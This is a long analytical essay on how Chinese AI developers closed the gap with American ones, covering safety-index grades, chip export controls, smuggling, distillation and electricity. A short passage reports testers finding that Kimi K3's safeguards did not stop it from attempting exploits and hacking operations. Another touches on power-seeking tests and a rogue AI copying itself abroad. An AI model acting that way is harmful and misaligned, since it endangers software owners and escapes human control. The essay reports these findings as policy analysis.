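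In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, had gone further at a summit in Seoul that May, when it joined OpenAI, Anthropic and others in promising to publish a safety framework by February 2025. Such a framework sets out which dangerous abilities a company will look for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. Z.ai still had not published one in July 2026, and neither had Alibaba or DeepSeek, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

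Seven outside experts graded nine companies for the index, using evidence gathered up to June 3, 2026. These are the grades of the American and Chinese companies. Risk assessment includes tests for dangerous abilities and checks by outsiders.

| Company | Country | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | United States | C | C+ | C+ |
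| Google DeepMind | United States | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | United States | D+ | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | China | D- | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | United States | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | China | F | F | F |

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stricter rules and called for a pause in 2023. The experts relied mostly on what companies publish, which puts companies that test in private at a disadvantage. Alibaba and DeepSeek, for example, did not answer the institute's questionnaire, while Z.ai did. To make the comparison fairer, the institute gave the experts a guide to Chinese regulation, and the panel included Yi Zeng, who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing.

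The index doesn't cover Moonshot, but government testers at UK AISI and CAISI found that the safeguards on its Kimi K3 model did not stop it from trying to write working attacks on software or from carrying out hacking operations. Nathan Labenz, an American podcaster who spent two weeks in China in July 2026, concluded that Chinese safeguards were weaker than the best American ones. He had no motive to exaggerate this, since he argues against using China as a reason to race in Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*.

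The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, has also tested Chinese models. In July 2025 it rated nine of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu as medium risk, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, but it kept most of the results anonymous. Its first tests, in April 2024, checked models for signs of power-seeking or hostility to people. ChinAI's *Abandoned?* reports that later rounds covered less.

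Chinese companies are therefore behind the three leading American ones on safety, but about level with xAI. This doesn't fit well with the theory that neglecting safety speeds up a company's development. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the best safety grades among these companies and also the most capable models, while xAI seems to have gained little from neglecting safety. The three leaders are also much richer than DeepSeek, so the comparison can't rule out that safety work slows development.

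### How much time could skipping the work save?

Developers don't publish full accounts of their safety spending, so any estimate rests on assumptions. A Chinese developer that wanted to do as much safety work as the leading American developers would have to pay for tests, wait for the results before releasing a model, and set aside some compute for research on alignment and control.

Alexander put the cost of a big American company's tests at $25 million. That would add 5% to the costs of a developer with an AI budget of $500 million, or 25% if the budget was $100 million. The formula used for the cost of safety laws converts 5% to 0.4 months and 25% to 1.8 months.

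| Work skipped | Assumption | Months saved |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous abilities | $25 million, from a budget of $500 million or $100 million | 0.4 to 1.8 |
| Waiting for the results | 2 to 8 weeks | 0.5 to 1.8 |
| Research on alignment and control | 5% to 10% of compute | 0.4 to 0.8 |

The total is between about one and four and a half months. The lower half is more plausible because Alibaba's budget is so large that $25 million hardly matters, Chinese salaries are lower, and Chinese companies already do some of this work. Anthropic's caution with Mythos could have delayed the public frontier by eight weeks at most, and few models are that dangerous. The assumptions could be wrong by a factor of two or more in either direction.

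Chinese developers also spend time complying with censorship rules that American developers don't face. If approval delays a launch by two to six months, a company could lose more time to content rules than it saves by neglecting catastrophic risks. A company that releases its model abroad first probably saves more time than it loses.

Even a saving of four months would not explain how China caught up. As with American safety testing, a constant saving can't explain a shrinking lag, and there is no sign that Chinese developers did more of this work in 2023, when they were more than a year behind, than they do now. China's binding rules also became stricter in August 2023, while the lag was falling fastest.

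Chinese laboratories may neglect safety partly because they are behind. Several people at the Shanghai conference told the Asia Society that American chip controls left the laboratories with less compute for testing. If they are right, Chinese companies might do more safety work if they had more chips, but they might equally use the chips for bigger models.

### Is China catching up on safety?

Thorbecke (2026) argues in *The AI arms race has a new front* that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a side issue. The official documents support this, since each revision of the framework has kept up with new risks and the Party's journal now discusses human extinction. According to The News International, Leia Wang of Carnegie argues that regulators shifted their focus in 2026 from the content AI produces to the actions it takes. Concern has also spread quickly before. In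 2023, Amodei himself saw little sense in slowing down.

Others think that development still comes first. Asia Society found that Chinese laboratories treat safety as a matter of complying with rules, and doubted that proposals based on loss of control would get far. Rapley (2026) writes in *America and China are stuck in different AI races* that Beijing takes many of AI's dangers seriously but does not intend to slow down. ifeng reported that Wang Ruomeng, in the speech announcing the new safety rules, also promised continued support for open AI development. Lee (2026) points out in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that at the September summit in Washington, neither government agreed to slow anything down.

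Part of the difference comes from how much each side trusts the state. If an AI went rogue, Chinese officials could shut it down, cut off the internet and detain the people responsible, according to The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026). Those measures might work against a model running in a Chinese data centre but would be less useful against one that had copied itself abroad. Wang doubts that either government is ready for a real loss of control.

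Both readings fit the evidence so far, because officials have changed what they say much more than what they require. The promised law could show which is right. Officials already get access to public chatbots before launch and can hold them back, so they could add tests for hacking or biological weapons without a new licensing system. They would need different experts, since judging whether a model can design a pathogen is much harder than checking what it says about Tiananmen Square. If the law required such tests, Chinese developers would lose most of whatever time they now save.

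## Chip limits and how Chinese developers make up for them

Chinese developers have far less computing power than American ones, largely because the American government restricts which chips they can buy. At the end of 2025, the five biggest American cloud companies owned about eight times as much computing power as all Chinese companies combined, even counting smuggled chips. That difference should put Chinese models about 17 months behind, by the formula for converting compute into months. The measured lag averages seven months, so something has made up for the other ten.

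### How the export controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, imposed the first broad controls on October 7, 2022. Anyone who wants to send China a chip above a certain performance, or a computer containing one, needs a licence, which officials normally refuse under a "presumption of denial". The rule covers many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so a factory in Taiwan can't simply supply China instead. It also restricts chipmaking machines and help from Americans in producing advanced chips.

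Nvidia kept designing chips that stayed just within the limits, and Washington kept moving the limits.

| Date | American decision | Nvidia data-centre chips China could buy |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for the fastest chips, normally refused | A800 and H800, with slower links between chips |
| October 2023 | Limits extended to the A800 and H800 | H20, with much less processing power |
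| April 2025 | Licence required for the H20 | None of the main models |
| July 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | H20 |
| January 2026 | H200 applications judged case by case | H200, in small numbers |
| November 2026 | Licences for foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies | H200 still possible, but Nvidia stopped selling it |

Some of these decisions were as much about trade as about AI. According to SemiAnalysis, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Washington had to let Nvidia resume sales in 2025 so that China would resume shipping materials such as rare earths.

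The H200 does arithmetic about as fast as the older H100 but has more memory. On December 8, 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of the H200 to China. The H200 was then the most powerful AI chip Washington had ever approved for China, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*. The rule in the Federal Register (2026) limited China to at most half as many of the chips as American customers got, required that the sales not make American customers wait longer, and required an independent American laboratory to test the shipments.

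Few chips reached China. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The main obstacle was the Chinese government. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that China refused most deliveries, and quotes a Georgetown researcher who thinks Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips. ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s in August. Each was allowed up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

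Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips in its third quarter, then said on November 17 that it had stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Huang, who had argued for these sales for years, had resigned as chief executive the week before.

Chinese companies also used American chips without importing them. The controls covered sales, so a Chinese company could legally rent chips over the internet from a data centre in Malaysia. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models this way. In May 2025 the administration stopped enforcing a set of worldwide licensing rules, and some Chinese companies may then have bought chips through foreign subsidiaries. A year later the bureau told exporters that such sales had required a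 licence since 2023, Quartz (2026) reported.

Under the November 2026 rule on renting, suppliers need a licence to provide chips to any data centre that gives Chinese companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's total is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Training DeepSeek V4 Pro in three months would have taken about 3,100 H100s, if each did 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The rule should therefore cover large training runs, and it counts linked data centres as one.

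Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence, so the rule has had little time to affect any Chinese model.

### How much compute each country has

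Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world's AI computing power. The world total was therefore about 20 million, of which the five big American cloud companies, including Google, had about 14 million and Chinese companies just over a million.

Those figures leave out smuggled and rented chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts smuggling through 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the smuggled chips cuts the American advantage from 14:1 to about 8:1, or to between 5:1 and 11:1 across that range. Trade records also suggest that smuggling is large. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. American prosecutors have also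 charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projected how much compute America and China would add in 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, America would add 31 times as much as China without smuggling, and ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. If the US government also approved the more modern Nvidia chip it was then considering, the ratio would fall to about two.

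| Comparison | American advantage | Predicted lag |
|---|---|---|
| Owned at end of 2025, without smuggled chips | 14 to 1 | 21 months |
| Owned at end of 2025, with smuggled chips | 8 to 1 | 17 months |
| All compute since 2022, from customs and production data | 7 to 1 | 16 months |
| Added in 2026, no smuggling | 31 to 1 | 27 months |
| Added in 2026, usual smuggling | 10 to 1 | 18 months |
| Added in 2026, modern chips sold to China | 2 to 1 | 6 months |

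The last three rows cover a single year's chips, so China's lag would approach those figures only if the ratio stayed the same for several years.

Newer figures suggest that China is adding very little computing power legally. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, will make chips equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia will make the equivalent of 23 million, 26 times as much. Nvidia's figure includes chips sold all over the world, but it excludes the chips that Google and Amazon make for themselves. The H200 sales add little to China's total, since $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 chips if each cost $30,000.

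The predicted lags are based on training compute growing 4.5-fold a year. The total computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If growth in training compute slows to that rate, an eight-to-one compute disadvantage will mean a lag of 27 months instead of 17.

### Huawei, LongCat and Huang's warning

An AI chip combines logic, which does the arithmetic, with high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the logic running. China has trouble making both. The export controls prevent its main chip manufacturer, SMIC, from buying the most advanced machines for printing circuits. SMIC fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC of Taiwan, which makes Nvidia's chips. Huawei's best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022.

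Memory is the tighter limit for now. Huawei's leading chip of 2025 contained logic from TSMC and memory from South Korea, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its foreign stockpile in 2026. Half of the 1.5 million chips it will make that year have slower memory, and Huawei designed them for the first stage of answering a request, when the model reads the prompt. Chinese high-bandwidth memory is enough for only about 240,000 chips. If Huawei had to rely entirely on that memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

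Huang's main argument against the controls is that they create a market for Nvidia's Chinese competitors. Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei, which spends the money on better chips. In April 2026 he said that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News. Chinese buyers have turned to Huawei, which overtook Nvidia as China's largest source of AI computing power in 2025, while Nvidia's official exports were on hold. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026).

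Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company, trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips, according to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026). By the end of June 2026, LongCat was among the three most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers choose between models. Popularity there depends on price as well as ability, and it doesn't show how much longer training took than it would have on Nvidia chips. SemiAnalysis reported that using domestic chips from Huawei delayed DeepSeek's next model. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy and poorly documented, and expects developers to prefer Western chips while they can get them.

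The second part of Huang's argument is weaker. Beijing was spending heavily on chipmaking years before 2022, and it turned away most of the H200 chips Washington later offered. That suggests China would build its own industry whatever Nvidia sold. The controls also limit what Huawei can do with its extra revenue, because it can't buy the machines they cover. Huang could still be right about the 2030s if the protected market produces a real competitor. But Chinese chips explain little of how China has been catching up so far. According to Technopolis News, every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Washington has never allowed China to buy.

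### Who wanted the controls?

If the "doomers" Huang complains about in Washington helped to bring about the export controls, then concern about AI safety has slowed China down.

The reasons given in the 2022 rule are mostly military. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military decisions and track its citizens. Designing nuclear weapons comes close to the catastrophic misuse that worries safety advocates, but none of these reasons involves people losing control of AI. The rule also tightened restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations that Washington had blacklisted between 2015 and 2021, well before most politicians had heard of AI safety. Some of them were blacklisted for work on supercomputers.

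Later rules continued to cite national security as their justification. The January 2026 rule even gave American leadership in AI as the reason for relaxing the controls. In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) used the vocabulary of people who expect AI to surpass humans, but its stated purpose was to stop Chinese companies from evading the existing limits. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote that rule.

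People worried about AI had some influence. Jason Matheny, who had studied catastrophic risks at Oxford, founded CSET in 2019 with money from Open Philanthropy, which also funds much AI-safety research. CSET's researchers worked out which chipmaking machines China could not build itself. Matheny advised the White House on technology and national security in 2021 and 2022, and left a few months before the first rule. Alexander also cites a Washington Examiner article that credits "effective altruists", members of a movement that includes many people working on AI risk, with some of the strongest bills to protect the American lead. Alexander is sympathetic to safety advocates and wants them to get the credit, while the article was presumably less friendly to them. Anthropic also lobbies for tighter controls, partly because it thinks a close race would leave companies less time for safety.

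So safety advocates probably helped, but the controls also had powerful backers with other motives. How much credit the advocates would need to offset the harm they supposedly did depends on how much the controls slowed China. The projections suggest that free sales would cut the predicted lag from 18 months to six. The measured lag is only about 40% of what the formula predicts, so the real effect of the controls may be closer to five months. It would be smaller still if Chinese companies could not have afforded the extra chips. Epoch AI found that the six leading Chinese companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

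If the five-month estimate is right, safety advocates would need only about 3% of the credit for the controls to offset the five-day delay that safety laws might cause American developers. They would need more than a third to offset the eight-week delay that caution over Mythos may have caused.

Alexander finds it odd that some people who warn that safety rules will make the United States lose the AI race don't mind selling chips to China. One of his examples is Sacks, who questioned the consensus in Washington that selling AI chips abroad was bad for the United States.

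### Better methods and published research

In December 2024 DeepSeek reported that training V3, the model on which it built R1, had cost $5.6 million. It calculated this by multiplying 2.79 million hours of H800 chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The figure left out salaries, the price of the chips and, as DeepSeek said in its report, earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek used 2,048 of the chips, which would have cost about $60 million at $30,000 each. Many people still took the $5.6 million figure as proof that Chinese engineers had found a far cheaper way to build AI.

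V3 was efficient, though. It uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters to produce each piece of text, and it does much of its arithmetic with short, less precise numbers, which take less computation. DeepSeek's engineers also rewrote the data-transfer code to make up for the H800's slow links.

American models were getting cheaper to train too. Amodei, whose company competes with DeepSeek, replied in January 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been trained up to a year before V3 for a few tens of millions of dollars. He guessed that the cost of training a model to a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year. At that rate, a model that cost $30 million to train would cost $7.5 million a year later, not much more than DeepSeek reported. Alexander also thinks Chinese models are no more efficient than American ones, and attributes most claims that they are to bad chip accounting.

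DeepSeek V4 Pro is harder to explain that way. The rough estimates imply that GPT-5 took about seven times as much training compute as V4 Pro, which reached the same ECI score eight and a half months later. If efficiency improves between 2.5-fold and fourfold a year everywhere, the delay explains a factor of two or three, leaving another factor of about three. Better Chinese engineering could account for the rest, but so could distillation, since a model that learns from another model's answers benefits from the compute used to train that model. The estimate for GPT-5 could also be wrong.

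Chinese developers also benefit from what others publish. In 2017, Google researchers published both the transformer, the design behind nearly all of these models, and the basic method that lets V3 use only some of its parameters at a time. Developers can also benefit just from knowing that an approach works. OpenAI kept the details of o1 secret but showed that a model could improve by reasoning at length before answering, and DeepSeek's R1 soon did the same.

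This sharing could explain most of the missing ten months. If methods improve 2.5-fold to fourfold a year and reach both countries at once, an eight-to-one compute disadvantage would put China nine or ten months behind, which is about its lag on private benchmarks. But methods don't reach both countries at once, because American companies now publish much less than they did in 2017, and nobody has measured how long a secret method takes to reach China.

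### Engineers and rivalry

China's supply of AI researchers grew quickly just before its models caught up. MacroPolo, an American think tank, found that among the top fifth of researchers at a leading AI conference, the share working in China rose from 11% in 2019 to 28% in 2022, while the share working in the United States fell from 59% to 42%. Researchers at Stanford's Hoover Institution later found that more than half of DeepSeek's roughly 200 researchers had never studied or worked outside China.

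Talent changed at about the right time to be a cause, unlike many of the other proposed causes. But its effect is hard to measure in months, because good researchers need chips for their experiments. Anthropic argues that a company with more compute can test more ideas and so finds more efficient methods, which means talent can't fully replace chips. Anthropic favors export controls, which this argument supports, but Chinese executives have also named the chip shortage as a main limit on their progress.

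Competition may push Chinese engineers to work faster. Gul writes that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google really compete at the frontier in the United States, whereas dozens of Chinese companies produce competitive models. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund's side project, and Z.ai came out of Tsinghua University. Xiaomi, which makes phones and household goods, released its first models in 2025. Within a year, those models accounted for nearly a fifth of the text processed on OpenRouter. Because China has so many competing developers, it stays close to the frontier even when one of them fails.

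But the same rivalry leaves each Chinese company with fewer chips. If ten companies equally shared the 1.7 million H100-equivalents China had at the end of 2025, each would have 170,000, compared with Google's 5 million. They would also repeat many of each other's experiments. A single company with all the chips might make faster progress, or it might become complacent. Gul's examples don't show which is more likely, and nobody has estimated by how many months the rivalry speeds or slows China's AI development.

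### Distillation

Distillation spares a developer much of the work of finding good answers by trial and error. American companies use the technique to make cheap versions of their own models, but they object when competitors violate their terms of service by distilling those models.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 150,000 to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. The White House issued a memo on the practice, and a House committee unanimously approved a bill against it. Anthropic also cites a Chinese state-owned outlet that called distillation a "back door" for Chinese laboratories, and a former ByteDance researcher who called it a shortcut. Anthropic still wants Congress to clarify that distillation attacks are illegal,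 so the law is evidently not settled.

DeepSeek had answered a similar accusation from OpenAI in 2025. During peer review of its *Nature* paper on R1, it said it had not deliberately trained V3 on answers from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that many web pages in its data contained text by those models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly.

Some of the best evidence on how much ability distillation transfers comes from DeepSeek's work with its own models. DeepSeek trained one copy of a much smaller model on about 800,000 examples prepared largely with R1, and trained another copy to reason by trial and error. On a mathematics contest for American high-school students, the first copy scored 72.6%, the second 47% and R1 itself 79.8%. Distillation therefore closed more than three-quarters of the gap between the second copy and R1.

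Learning from a competitor's model is harder because American companies hide most of their models' reasoning, whereas DeepSeek could use R1's in full. Researchers at Berkeley found in 2023 that models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its style but little of its knowledge. Distillation works best on the kinds of questions the developer asked the original model, which may be one reason Chinese models do better on public benchmarks than on private ones.

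The exchanges that Anthropic counted could have helped some companies more than others. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are less than a fifth of the number of examples in its own experiment, while Moonshot's 3.4 million are more than four times the number in that experiment. MiniMax collected by far the most but did not have China's best model, so the number of exchanges alone can't explain how good a model is. Nobody outside these companies knows how well their models would have done without Claude's answers.

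If shared methods bring the predicted lag down to nine or ten months, and the measured average is seven, then distillation, rented chips and better Chinese engineering together can explain at most about three months of further reduction. That maximum would be higher if methods reach China slowly.

Anthropic hopes that ending both distillation and access to controlled chips would give America a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. On these assumptions, removing the smuggled chips would add about three months to China's lag and ending distillation up to three more, bringing it to at most 13 months. Ending the rental of foreign chips would also add to the lag, so the lower end of Anthropic's range is plausible, although Chinese companies will keep the chips they already have.

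It is too early to say whether either crackdown caused the longer lag that Ahmed warned of in late November, because American models were also improving unusually fast. 2027 will be a better test, because Chinese developers will have to train new models with less access to rented chips and to answers from American models.

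## Electricity supply

Chinese developers are short of chips but have plenty of electricity. Yew and Wen (2026) report in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* that China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States. OpenAI calls the difference an "electron gap" and warns that America can't keep its lead in AI while it persists. But China's AI chips need only about 0.2% of the country's electricity, so a much smaller grid could have run them. Electricity may matter more in the United States, where companies have about eight times as much computing power to run.

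### From the power station to the model

A power plant's capacity is the most power it can produce at any moment. A 1-gigawatt (GW) plant running at full power all year would produce 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours. High-voltage transmission lines carry the electricity to a substation near the data centre, where transformers lower the voltage. Inside the data centre, the electricity runs the chips, the equipment around them and the cooling. The chips use only about 40% of the electricity, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

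Epoch AI also estimates that the world's AI data centres had a capacity of about 30 GW in late 2025. That is about 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, for each of the 20 million H100-equivalents that existed then. At that rate, training DeepSeek V4 Pro on 3,100 H100s for three months would have used about 10 million kilowatt-hours, as much as nearly 1,000 American households use in a year.

The slowest stage decides when a data centre can start work. Elon Musk's xAI got a 140-megawatt data centre running in 122 days, according to Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*. A new transmission line in a rich country can take four to eight years. Before connecting a large site, the grid operator also has to check that it won't overload the existing lines. AI makes this harder because the servers' demand can swing by more than half their rated capacity within a second, according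 to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. (The IEA, or International Energy Agency, advises governments on energy.)

### How the two grids compare

China added 543 GW of generating capacity in 2025, according to Energy Connects' *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk* (2026). That equals about 41% of total US capacity. Xinhua's *China's power consumption hits 10-trln-kWh milestone in 2025* (2026) reports that Chinese electricity use grew by 5%. This increase of about 500 TWh was more than the 485 TWh that all the world's data centres used that year. US demand grew by 2%, and data centres caused about half of the increase, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*.

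| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity generated, 2025 | 10.6 trillion kWh | 4.4 trillion kWh |
| Installed capacity | 3,890 GW (end of 2025) | 1,318 GW (around the start of 2025) |
| Expected additions over five years | 3,400 GW | nearly 600 GW |
| Electricity used by data centres | 170 TWh (2025) | 192 TWh (2024) |
| Data centres' share of all electricity | 1.6% | 4.7% |
| Price for data centres, per kWh | about 3 cents | about 9 cents |
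| Wait for a grid connection | "a non-issue" | up to 7 years in Northern Virginia |

The expected additions are BloombergNEF's forecast. China's own plan for 2026 to 2030 is much lower, at 1,500 GW, but the country would add that much in under three years at the 2025 pace.

*Electricity may shift balance of power in AI race* (Zheng, 2026), published in the state-owned China Daily, takes the 3-cent price from a Washington Post calculation. *China Is Winning the Electricity Race So Far*, a summary by the American manufacturers' association NAM, reports that the Wall Street Journal found a smaller difference, with some Chinese data centres paying half of American rates.

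Forecasts of data-centre electricity demand differ widely. *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026), a Global Times article, cites an official projection that Chinese centres will use 800 TWh in 2030. For the United States, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026) projects 649 TWh, with a range of 521 to 843. Together these come to about 1,450 TWh, yet the IEA expects data centres worldwide to use only 950 TWh. The Chinese projection appears to be the outlier. The IEA's earlier outlook, *Energy demand from AI*, projected that Chinese demand would rise by 175 TWh between 2024 and 2030, while the official figure implies a rise of 630 TWh between 2025 and 2030.

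### Does China have twice the capacity it needs?

David Fishman, a consultant in Shanghai who studies the Chinese power industry, told Fortune that China's reserve margin had never fallen below 80% to 100%. Roytburg (2025), in *AI experts return from China stunned*, takes this to mean at least twice the capacity the country needs. A reserve margin is the capacity left over at the moment of highest demand, as a share of that demand:

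reserve margin = (capacity − peak demand) / peak demand

A margin of 100% would mean twice the necessary capacity, and 80% would mean 1.8 times. American regional grids typically keep about 15%.

China's reserve margin depends on how one counts wind and solar. Demand peaked at about 1,500 GW in the summer of 2025, and installed capacity reached 3,890 GW by the end of the year. That gives a margin of about 160%, even higher than Fishman's figure. But 1,200 GW of that capacity was solar, which produces nothing after dark, and 640 GW was wind, according to pv magazine's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026). Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026) reports that wind and solar made up 47.3% of China's capacity but only 22% of its output.

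Planners therefore count only the part of each plant's capacity that they can expect at peak times. PJM, the largest American grid operator, counts 13% of solar capacity, 34% of onshore wind and 84% of coal, according to CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper from a Washington think tank. Using PJM's percentages for China, and treating everything except wind and solar like coal, gives

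1,200 × 0.13 + 640 × 0.34 + 2,050 × 0.84 ≈ 2,100 GW

That is a reserve margin of about 40%. The estimate is crude, because China has a lot of hydropower and its demand peaks at different times from PJM's. But it suggests that China could keep an American-style 15% reserve and still have about 370 GW to spare, 12 times the capacity of all the world's AI data centres in late 2025. Goldman Sachs similarly forecast that China would have 400 GW of spare capacity in 2030. So Fishman's percentage overstates China's reserve margin, but he is right that the country has far more power than its data centres need.

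Spare capacity nationally doesn't prevent local shortages. In September 2021, a coal shortage led to power cuts in many Chinese provinces. In August 2022, a drought emptied the reservoirs of Sichuan, which depends on hydropower, and factories there had to shut. The China Electricity Council, an industry body, predicted that China would have enough power overall in 2026 but that supply would be tight in some regions in summer, according to Webull's *Electricity consumption is expected to increase by 5%-6% year-on-year in 2026*.

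Chinese power plants also stand idle more than they used to. According to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026), they ran for the equivalent of 3,119 hours at full power in 2025, about 36% of the year and 312 hours less than in 2024. Capacity grew by 16.1% while demand grew by 5%. Some of the drop was inevitable, because solar panels work fewer hours than coal plants.

### Data centres in the west

China's best conditions for solar and wind power are in the north and west, but most of its people and companies are in the east. In 2022 the government launched the "Eastern Data, Western Computing" programme to move data centres closer to the power. Inner Mongolia has more than 100 data centres operating or in development. In August 2026 two of its cities, Hohhot and Ulanqab, signed deals worth $20.3 billion with companies including ByteDance's cloud business. Zhongwei, in the Ningxia region, began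 supplying data centres directly from 500 megawatts of solar panels in May and plans to add 1,500 megawatts of wind power.

A data centre's distance from users doesn't matter much for training, because no customer is waiting for a reply. When customers use a model, signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a data centre 2,000 kilometres away adds about 20 milliseconds to each round trip. Somebody waiting several seconds for a chatbot's answer won't notice, but the delay could matter for a self-driving car or a stock trade.

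A bigger problem is that many of these centres have been underused. Reuters reported in July 2025 that utilisation was only around 20% to 30%. Local governments had often built them before finding customers, and a centre with a few thousand chips of mixed makes is of little use for training a large model. These sites had land, buildings and cheap power, but they lacked customers or suitable chips.

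China can also send the electricity east. By July 2026 it had 43 ultra-high-voltage lines, and its regions could exchange more than 380 GW, according to Li. These lines reduce the risk of shortages in eastern cities, but they cost money, and electricity for a data centre near Shanghai probably costs more than 3 cents. The price comparison therefore favours China most for training in western China.

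### What cheap electricity is worth

A 1 GW data centre running at full power all year uses 8.76 TWh of electricity. That costs about $263 million at the Chinese price of 3 cents per kilowatt-hour and $788 million at 9 cents, a difference of about $525 million a year.

The chips cost much more than the electricity. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by researchers at Georgetown University, Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, projected that the leading system of 2030 would need 9 GW and $200 billion of hardware, or about $22 billion per GW. If the hardware lasts five years, that is about $4.4 billion per GW each year.

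| Yearly cost of a 1 GW data centre | At 3 cents | At 9 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | $4.44 billion | $4.44 billion |
| Electricity | $0.26 billion | $0.79 billion |
| Total | $4.71 billion | $5.23 billion |

The Chinese price therefore cuts the total by about 10%. *Why American data centers can't plug in* (Works in Progress, 2026) reports that Stargate, OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, will cost well over $40 billion for 1.2 GW. That is at least $33 billion per GW, partly because it includes more than hardware. At that cost, the Chinese price would cut the total by only about 7%.

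If a developer spent the whole saving on more compute, the formula for converting compute into months gives

months gained = 12 × ln(5.23 / 4.71) / ln(4.5) ≈ 0.8

With the Abilene figure, the gain is 0.6 months. Cheap electricity therefore gains a developer about three weeks, and only if it can spend the savings on more chips. Many Chinese developers can't, and those that use smuggled chips probably pay extra for them. A 12% markup on the hardware would cancel the whole saving.

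Cheap power makes inefficient Chinese chips more affordable to run. If electricity costs a third as much, a chip can use three times as much of it for each calculation without raising the bill. Lin Boqiang, an energy economist at Xiamen University, told Zheng that China's energy surge was meant to offset the American chip controls. But a company still needs more of the inefficient chips to do the same work, and Huawei can't make enough of them.

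### Did electricity help China catch up?

China had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. At 1.5 kilowatts each, they would need 2.6 GW, or about 22 TWh a year, which is 0.2% of the electricity China generated. Even if each drew three times as much power, they would need only about 0.6%. Most of the 170 TWh that Chinese data centres used presumably went to ordinary computing, such as video, shopping and payments.

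If China had generated only as much electricity as the United States in 2025, its AI chips would still have needed less than 2% of the total, even if they had used three times as much power. Losing more than half of its electricity would have done enormous damage to Chinese industry, but the government could still have found enough for DeepSeek and Moonshot. Because chips were the binding constraint, the extra electricity is very unlikely to have helped either company release a model sooner.

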